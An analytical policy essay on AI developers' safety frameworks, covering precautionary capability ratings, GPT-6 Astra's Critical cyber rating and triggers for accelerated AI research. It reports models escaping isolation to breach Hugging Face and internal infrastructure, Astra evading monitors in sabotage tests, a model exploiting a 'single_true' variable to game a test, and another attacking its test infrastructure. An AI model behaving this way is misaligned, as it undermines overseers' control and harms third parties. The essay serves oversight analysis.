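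OpenAI's framework has only narrower rules. Staff start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the model needs extra safeguards during development. Neither rule covers a model that might be above a threshold but probably isn't.

In biology, OpenAI acted as if it had Anthropic's rule. It described its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could give a novice enough help to meet that threshold.

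OpenAI still rates new models this way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four tests of the High threshold in biology. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of the questions, so it also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
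| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four tests. One pass depends entirely on how OpenAI counts refusals, and OpenAI thinks this test and the one on unpublished protocols may be too easy for current models. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High "precautionarily" and said laboratory studies might lead it to reconsider.

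That was more than a year after the first precautionary rating. Google took about three months to decide that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had been below its weapons threshold after all. OpenAI has less reason to hurry once the safeguards are in place, and rating a model too high is better than rating it too low. But outsiders who see a "High" rating can't tell whether OpenAI believes the model is dangerous or just can't show that it's safe.

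OpenAI ruled out Critical capability in biology after Astra scored below the mark on all four tests of biological prediction, three of them new. It scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60 on one protein test and at most 0.45 against 0.75 on a test about which animal cells certain coronaviruses can enter. The weak point in this evidence is that the marks may be set in the wrong place. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and for the three new tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

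One of the older tests went wrong in a different way. The model had to pick out working protein designs without being told how many of the candidates worked. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that there was exactly one, because a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has retired the test.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, too. Under a rule like its 2025 one, a company facing this kind of growing doubt must add safeguards even if no single test result settles the question.

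### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had the same kind of doubt about Astra in cybersecurity, but it got an answer within a month.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI deploys the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
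| September 1 | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| December 1 | The UK AI Security Institute publishes its own tests |

OpenAI based its August finding on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts, and published it a day after reaching it. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls, including isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also said it would have government agencies and some AI safety organizations test the model.

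Some Astra training and evaluations continued because they already met the stricter standard. OpenAI was moving the paused safety and alignment research to the new environments before the other paused workloads.

OpenAI's new monitoring system also has a "cannot rule out" rule. When the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

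#### The evidence for Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI questioned the score because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw, recalled from its training data. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

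The most telling tests had no known answer. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of widely used, hardened software and a goal, and let it work with up to 64 copies of itself. Experts watched for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts noticed that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

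Irregular, a security company, tested Astra independently. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ten longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, 32 points higher than Sol's.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Because seven is a small sample, this result is compatible with Astra solving about a third of such challenges, if these are typical of their kind.

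It's debatable whether Astra met the threshold as written. OpenAI requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and its published account of the expert-led tests describes a browser and an operating system. Irregular's results suggest that Astra falls just short of that requirement. A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal, which fits the browser test fairly well. Given the doubt, OpenAI chose the higher tier, which seems right for a model that had broken into a current browser on its own.

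Three months after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, added evidence on attacks against whole networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, it was news that a model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete an attack on a small and weakly defended network.

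*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, set out to measure whether a model can find its own way into a network. The new network was a good test of this because it had stronger controls and the institute hadn't planted a way in. The conditions still favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker extra access at the start. The result supports OpenAI's rating of the model's capability, but it doesn't show what someone could do with the public version.

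#### What OpenAI added before release

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release. It had been working on them since early August.

The first layer is the model's own refusals. On a set of jailbreak attempts in cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. Detectors also monitor the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer and can hold the answer back while a second system checks it.

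OpenAI also restricts who gets the full capability. On tasks that required a working demonstration of an exploit, Astra completed 2.4% in its normal configuration and 92% in Daybreak Blue, a configuration for vetted defenders. The restriction therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets those users and whether anyone steals their accounts, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

The safeguards have to cover the model's own conduct as well as misuse. A monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that goes beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss things or intervene too late. It doesn't cover one of the APIs through which customers can use Astra, and for some requests through another API, it can only send an alert.

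Astra's written reasoning also reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and when OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors in sabotage tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions and that, overall, it breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Those points are somewhat reassuring, but monitors are meant to catch the occasions when a model doesn't behave as usual.

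OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organizations, with wider access to follow over the next few days, according to OpenAI's launch post.

#### The Hugging Face incident was separate

Earlier that summer, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI has said repeatedly that Astra wasn't involved, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributes the breach to another unreleased model.

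The two events are easy to confuse because OpenAI responded to both at about the same time, and some of the measures overlap. In its September account, OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's, to the incident. The August 7 finding led OpenAI to pause Astra work that did not meet the new security controls. The large training run that resumed on August 28 had been on hold for longer, while OpenAI raised its safety and security standards for training.

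OpenAI began the two-week pause to fix its infrastructure after models did something they weren't supposed to, not because of a capability rating. A framework that reacts only to capability tiers would not have triggered the pause. Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

OpenAI used the incident to build a new test, in which a model faces very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. In a later note to the system card, OpenAI cautioned that a model that never fails such tests isn't necessarily reliable in other settings.

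### How much warning OpenAI had

In this case the precautionary finding worked as a release trigger should, giving OpenAI 27 days between the "cannot rule out" announcement and the release. OpenAI used that time to extend monitoring, move work to more secure systems and test its safeguards. If it had waited for confirmation before acting, it would have had two days for this work or would have had to delay the release.

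It came too late to trigger safeguards during development. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still being built, but by August 7 Astra already existed and staff were using it. Any earlier work on Astra was done under weaker rules. OpenAI had monitored its frontier training runs and internal coding agents, but not every run in which a model could use tools. By luck, the Hugging Face incident had prompted stricter controls shortly before, so the gap was smaller than it might have been.

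The High tier was the other possible source of warning. OpenAI deployed its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February, about six months before the Astra finding. If effective compute grew 9x a year, it would have grown roughly 3x in that time, and at 81x a year it would have grown 9x. Both are smaller than the 9.6x buffer in the previous section's main example. The comparison is rough because cyber skill needn't follow effective compute, but it suggests that High is a poor substitute for an alert threshold.

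The High tier helped OpenAI prepare its defences. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February, and Astra's protections build on those of GPT-5.6. A company with no safeguards in August could hardly have released Astra safely in four weeks.

The High rating was much less useful as a forecast. It covers models that have just crossed the lower threshold as well as those about to cross the upper one, and GPT-5.6 Sol received the same rating as the models before it. By the time OpenAI tested Astra, it had retired the two tests it used for the High cyber threshold because models were scoring at or near the maximum. OpenAI publishes indicative thresholds for its biology tests but not for its cyber tests, so readers of the GPT-5.6 results had no threshold to compare the cyber scores with.

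A better test might not have given more notice. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% of Irregular's 226 challenges and Astra solved 38%, so an alert set at 10% would have gone off one model earlier. But in an OpenAI test of software like that used in its own systems, Sol succeeded on only 1 of 22 targets, while Astra succeeded on 10. Sol also had no successes on the UK institute's network. Someone watching those results would have thought Critical was some way off. For earlier notice, OpenAI would have needed to count partial progress or choose in advance which test to rely on.

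OpenAI also had 16 months after April 2025 to write its standard for Critical safeguards. Version 2 was still in force when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although OpenAI had expected to update it first. Axios reported in August that most of the document dated from 2023.

This makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development until it had specified those safeguards. Astra wasn't officially Critical before September 1, so one could argue that the halt didn't yet apply. By September 1, OpenAI had put new controls in place and declared them sufficient. On that reading, the framework's strictest sanction never took effect, because the model went from "perhaps Critical" to "Critical, with adequate safeguards" on a single day. Under Anthropic's 2025 default, the halt would have begun on August 7. A new version of the framework should specify which duties start when OpenAI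 "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical and which wait for confirmation.

### Discretion and the releases of rivals

OpenAI relies on judgment because test scores can mislead, as Astra's results show. Under a mechanical rule, a perfect score on a contaminated benchmark would have counted as valid, and Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets might have kept the model in the High tier. OpenAI wants the Safety Advisory Group to weigh how sound each test is, and wants safeguards to be as targeted and undisruptive as the risk allows.

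*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the new framework leaves little to hold the company to. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't specify what level of assurance is enough. The paper predicts that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and that the advisory group and the board probably wouldn't successfully object. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent outsiders would audit its ratings, but now it brings in outside testers only if it decides that a model warrants it.

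The Astra case is consistent with this. OpenAI used its discretion cautiously when it announced an unflattering finding early and chose the higher tier. But it used the same discretion to decide that the safeguards were sufficient, two days before a major launch and with no published Critical standard to check the decision against. Irregular and the UK institute both provided evidence about the model's capability, which was already largely settled by then. The harder question was whether the safeguards would hold.

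OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a model less carefully. The clause rests on an argument about marginal risk. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from an unguarded rival, strict limits on OpenAI's model burden its users and prevent little harm. To relax its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

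*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, though harshly critical elsewhere, calls this clause good on the whole. The clause may make it easier for OpenAI to admit it if its safeguards are ever inadequate. The article is skeptical that OpenAI will stay more protective than its rival, but argues that a public promise with evidence is better than no promise.

The clause has a weakness even if OpenAI follows it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of harmful requests and a careless rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could then drop to 25% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and each small relaxation may look negligible next to what the rival has already done. If several developers had such a clause, the safeguards of the least careful company in the market would determine how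 far they could all relax theirs.

Rivals' releases can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The duty of public acknowledgement doesn't apply to that step. OpenAI didn't cite a rival's model as a reason for lighter safeguards in its August and September posts on Astra, but under the framework it could have given such a model some weight in the ordinary review without having to say so.

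## Detecting faster progress

Alert thresholds and tiers depend on how capable a particular model is. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have triggers based on how fast AI is improving. These are the main relative triggers still in force, and all of them concern the automation of AI research. If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, capabilities could grow too fast for the companies' testing schedules and safety buffers. For example, a developer that tests every six months needs a buffer about three times as large if effective compute grows 81x a year rather than 9x.

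Anthropic's trigger is the only one of these known to have fired. The company announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, three months after concluding that it hadn't.

### Anthropic's doubled-progress test

In principle, Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, the company assesses only AI research. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

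In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic tests for the second situation in four steps:

1. It estimates how fast overall AI capabilities are improving. An expected pace counts as well as an observed one.
2. It compares this with the pace it would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to AI research. The actual pace must be at least double.
3. It makes the same comparison with the fastest pace it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. Again the pace must be at least double.
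4. It asks whether automated research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one, so the yearly growth factor is squared. In Anthropic's illustration, the ordinary 9x a year (3x from compute times 3x from algorithms) becomes 81x. Doubling the factor to 18x would mean progress only about 30% faster than the baseline.

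Squaring also makes the result very sensitive to the baseline. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the test as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It estimated progress in that period at 35x a year, which squares to about 1,200x. Anthropic offers 9x only as an example, and version 3.4 doesn't set a figure. A drafter who wants others to be able to check a "doubling" should publish a figure.

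### Why doubled productivity isn't doubled progress

Readers noticed that the phrase "doubling the rate of progress" in version 3.0 was ambiguous. It could have meant that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, or that researchers were twice as productive. In April 2026, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the first, and added that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

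In the 9x example, compute and algorithms each contribute 3x a year. Doubling the speed of overall progress means growing 81x a year, since 81 is 9². If compute still grows 3x, algorithms have to contribute the other 27x. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

Researchers also need compute for their experiments, so making them more productive doesn't speed up algorithmic progress by the same factor. Suppose the pace of algorithmic progress rises with researchers' productivity to the power 0.4. If productivity doubles, algorithmic progress is 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as fast. Algorithms then improve by a factor of 3^1.32, or about 4.3, in a year, and effective compute grows about 12.8x, only 16% faster than the baseline on a log scale. For effective compute to grow 81x in a year, productivity would have to rise by a factor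 of 3^(1/0.4), or about 16.

The exponent of 0.4 is illustrative, and nobody knows the real one with confidence. But under almost any plausible value, a company's engineers could become several times more productive well before the company met Anthropic's threshold.

### What changed in July 2026

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Anthropic compared the actual pace of progress only with the pace it would expect without AI. Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach in two ways. It added the comparison with the fastest sustained pace, and it requires that the trend "seems likely to" lead to greater acceleration, where version 3.1 required only that it "could".

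The table shows the effect of the added comparison, assuming the conditions about cause and future acceleration hold. The rates of progress are hypothetical and are given in points per year on a capability index.

| Actual pace | Expected without AI | Fastest earlier pace | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | 14 | fires | fires |
| 24 | 10 | 14 | fires | silent |
| 14 | 6 | 14 | fires | silent |
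| 28 | 20 | 14 | silent | silent |

Anthropic made the change because of cases like the third row, where automated research offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress and the overall pace is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend may well continue at the same pace instead of speeding up. It wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

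The change is reasonable if speed is the only concern. But Anthropic also associates this threshold with the danger that AI systems might produce much of the research behind its risk assessments, and might manipulate that research. This danger depends on how much of the work AI does, regardless of the overall pace. In the third row, AI accounts for 8 of the 14 points of progress. Anthropic's other test, full replacement of its research staff, would detect the danger very late.

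Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards. A threshold on the share of research that AI does would be a good candidate.

The change was awkwardly timed, since version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a week before the date Anthropic's August Risk Report applies to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the new wording harder to parse but fine. More generally, he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule, especially in response to a pending event. He expects companies to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

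In this case the change probably didn't alter the outcome. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, in August Anthropic didn't believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. If that is correct, its progress would probably have fallen short of the version 3.1 threshold too.

### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's thresholds

Google DeepMind has two critical capability levels for AI research. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if its use in AI development has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't specify how much acceleration is substantial or which years count as historical. A model reaches the higher "automation level 1" if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

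Google uses these levels mainly to recommend how well developers should protect a model's weights. It recommends stronger security at the acceleration level and even stronger security at the automation level, though it says the whole field would have to adopt that higher standard. It also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use. Development doesn't automatically stop when a model reaches either level.

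Google has a good argument for using its own rate of progress as evidence. In other areas, outsiders may work much harder than Google's testers to draw out a dangerous ability, and Google has to allow for that. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so if its models were speeding up that research, its own staff should be among the first to notice. The Gemini safety reports and model cards published up to July 2026 record no alert in this area.

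OpenAI's framework has two tiers for AI self-improvement, the lower based on productivity and the upper on progress. A model reaches the lower tier, High, if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. At this tier, OpenAI requires only stronger security controls.

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and gives two signs of this. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". The model has to sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. A Critical rating for AI research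 calls for the same halt in development as a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

| Company | Pace required | Baseline | Effective compute per year, if the baseline is 9x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not specified |
| Anthropic | 2x | Pace without significant AI help | 81x |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5x | 2024 | About 59,000x |

The last figure, 9⁵, isn't a forecast, but it shows that the two companies' numbers have different purposes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic called its threshold a "potential early warning" in the August report. Anthropic was worried about runaway progress, in which effective compute grows by something like 10³ to 10¹⁰ times within a year.

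OpenAI's lagging indicator falls inside that range, so a company that waited for it would halt development after the dangerous period had begun. To halt earlier, the company would need the leading indicator to trigger first. OpenAI has not specified how it would test for a "superhuman" research scientist. The seven-point safety summary at the start of the GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't mention AI self-improvement, but presumably would have if OpenAI had found the model Critical in that area.

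### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to assess automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

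The sample size alone is a serious limitation. Even if all 16 people had given the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence and assuming a random sample. Staff can also judge their own productivity better than the company's overall rate of progress, which is what the threshold concerns.

Anthropic has better records of productivity than a survey can provide. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, as a research preview. Lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer.

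The four flat years before 2025 are a good baseline, so something clearly changed that year. But lines of code are an input to research. An engineer who merges five times as much code may be running more useful experiments or just writing longer programs.

For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also used an internal test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The test leaves out problems that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

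| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| "Model 2", for internal use only | 62.8% |

These figures come from Mowshowitz's account of the report. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, even though the choice of problems disadvantaged the older model, so differences of a few points probably don't mean much. The gain by Model 2 is larger and more interesting.

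On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, or about one month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that this score understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic hadn't given it a broad range of general skills. If he's right, an index of overall capability can miss a model that is unusually good at AI research, the kind most likely to speed up progress.

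The index showed one large jump when Mythos Preview scored several months ahead of the earlier trend, but Anthropic didn't think AI assistance had caused it. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the fairly steady trend with the acceleration he saw elsewhere.

Anthropic concluded in August that it hadn't met the threshold. It said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported, because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. The company reached similar conclusions about individual models in its system cards. It judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and didn't cross the acceleration threshold, and it considered the model comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research. It placed Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers and engineers.

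### How the finding changed in November

After reviewing the February report, METR investigated again with much better access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Its main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026).

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that the current pace of progress was about twice that between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more.

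With a baseline of 9x a year, the ends of that interval, ratios of 1.3 and 3, correspond to annual growth of about 17x and 729x. Anthropic's threshold of 81x lies between them, so the estimate neither establishes nor rules out a doubling.

METR also reassessed the mid-July models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic changed its position within days.

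| Date (2026) | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Not met, with less confidence than before |
| Early November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | Pace has roughly doubled; threshold plausibly crossed by July |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
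| November 10 | Anthropic's second amendment | Met |

Zinner points out that the last two findings can both be true, though they look contradictory. Anthropic based its November 10 decision on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on results from the models it already had. The system card covers one existing model.

Some analysts, including Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra based her November 6 conclusion on the public version of METR's report. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the redacted material. She warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling doesn't show that another will follow, or how soon.

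### Baselines that move

A relative trigger can miss steady acceleration if its baseline keeps moving. Suppose progress becomes 40% faster every year and a developer compares each year with the previous one. The ratio is 1.4 each time, so a trigger set at 2 never fires, even though after three years the pace is 2.7 times what it was at the start.

Anthropic's rule avoids this by excluding periods when AI contributed significantly to research. But Anthropic has to decide when that began, and its own data show how hard this is. METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, about eight months after Claude Code appeared. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% on average over that period, a measured doubling would really be a 2.2-fold increase over the pace without AI, and the trigger would fire late.

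OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline is simpler and harder to manipulate. It becomes less convenient over time, because newer models reach the ceiling of the tests that measured progress in 2024, but that is a smaller problem than letting a company choose its baseline afterwards.

### Finding the cause

Even if progress has sped up, AI may not be the cause, because the big developers have also been buying more chips and hiring more people. METR's central estimate shows how much a rule's exact wording can matter.

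If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, progress without AI would still have been 1.4 times as fast as before. The actual pace is then 2/1.4, or about 1.43, times the pace without AI. Read strictly, Anthropic's second step requires this ratio to be 2. When the pace has exactly doubled, the ratio reaches 2 only if AI caused the entire increase.

The test can also be read more loosely, as Cotra summarizes it, to require a doubling, plausibly due to AI, of the fastest earlier pace. Anthropic's fourth step is to determine whether automation is a plausible and substantial cause, which would be largely redundant if the second step had already excluded every other cause. METR's central figures meet the threshold under the looser reading but not under the strict one.

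A drafter can remove the ambiguity by specifying whether the "expected" pace accounts for the compute and staff that the company actually added. Leaving them out seems better for an early warning. A boom in chip purchases will sometimes trigger the alert, but the resulting progress would strain the company's testing schedule just as much as equally fast progress from another cause.

### Waiting for a trend

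A single model is not enough evidence that progress has sped up permanently. At twice the usual pace, a company gains one extra month of progress every month. A model that is four months ahead of the trend may therefore reflect four months of doubled progress or one unusually good training run. Mythos Preview was several months ahead of the trend, and Anthropic attributed that to causes other than AI assistance.

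More models would settle the question, but a company that produces a new generation every three or four months would need nine months to a year to see three of them. In nine months, effective compute grows about 5x at the ordinary pace and 27x at the doubled pace.

Anthropic's rule doesn't require it to wait that long, because the minimum of three generations applies only to the earlier pace it uses for comparison, and Anthropic can act on progress it expects. It did so in November, probably sooner than a rule based on observed results would have allowed. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and a company could delay saying that it expects a doubling until the finding was convenient.

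OpenAI's lagging indicator involves a wait of "several months". If that means three, a company would make about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the indicator was met.

### Evidence that only the developer holds

Outsiders can track the public scores of released models, but they can't see how much of a company's research is done by AI, how much compute goes into experiments, or how good its unreleased models are. For example, only Anthropic could have revealed that Model 2 existed.

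METR saw much of this information, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the published assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose which ones depended on redacted material.

Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a better reason for secrecy than most, since describing how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Full publication might not have resolved the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it.

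Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" and is subject to more outside scrutiny. If a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly unredacted version and publish an assessment.

In its November finding, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold because of its overall pace and the models it expected to build, a day after stating that its newest model hadn't met it. On a literal reading, the company can be over the threshold without having a highly capable model, and the duty to seek external review then doesn't yet apply. Anthropic has also committed to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument for safety. That commitment avoids the gap by including highly capable models that the company will "imminently develop".

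Google's framework has a similar mismatch. It attaches safeguards to individual models, but Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models integrated into its researchers' workflows. If a trigger measures a company's rate of progress, the resulting duties should apply to the company from the day of the finding, whichever model it releases next.

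## What developers already have to report

Most of the triggers described so far lead to work inside the company. Far fewer require the developer to tell anyone outside it, and those that do usually depend on a release, an accident or the size of a training run. No known reporting duty applies when a model crosses an alert threshold.

### Voluntary promises

Google's promise is the narrowest. It aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if it finds that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This may include the model's characteristics, the design and results of the tests, and Google's plans for reducing the risk. Google sets no deadline and doesn't name an authority.

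The word "unmitigated" excludes most of the cases a government might want to hear about. Google doesn't make a general release until a governance body has accepted the remaining risk, so a model that reaches a critical level should have safeguards before its general release. The promise mainly covers the time after Google finds that a model has reached a critical level but before it has safeguards in place, and cases where the safeguards fail. It probably wouldn't have applied to either of the Gemini alerts, since Google found no model at a critical level and released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the one doubtful case, with safeguards.

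Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis of a model in two cases, both of which depend on comparisons between models. The first is when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analyzed. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks that significantly exceed those it has already analyzed, in which case it publishes the analysis within 30 days. The second promise covers only automated research and sabotage by misaligned models, not weapons.

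The second promise is unusual because it can produce a public warning, before any harm, about a model that nobody outside the company can use. The 30 days aren't much of a problem, because effective compute grows about 1.2x in that time at 9x a year, and 1.4x at 81x a year. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, and Anthropic sets no deadline for reaching it. Its regular Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which an auditor could check more easily than "significantly exceed".

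Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, one of them already in heavy internal use, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

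An earlier commitment had a clearer reference point. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had not found that the model crossed a threshold. Because the baseline was fixed at Opus 4.5, it couldn't rise with each release.

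Anthropic used a share prospectus to disclose its November finding on faster AI progress. The prospectus existed only because the company was going public, so a safety rule can't rely on this kind of disclosure.

### The EU's notice to the Commission

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's condition for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due before the model is finished. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives the deadline in *Article 52*, its annotated copy of the provision.

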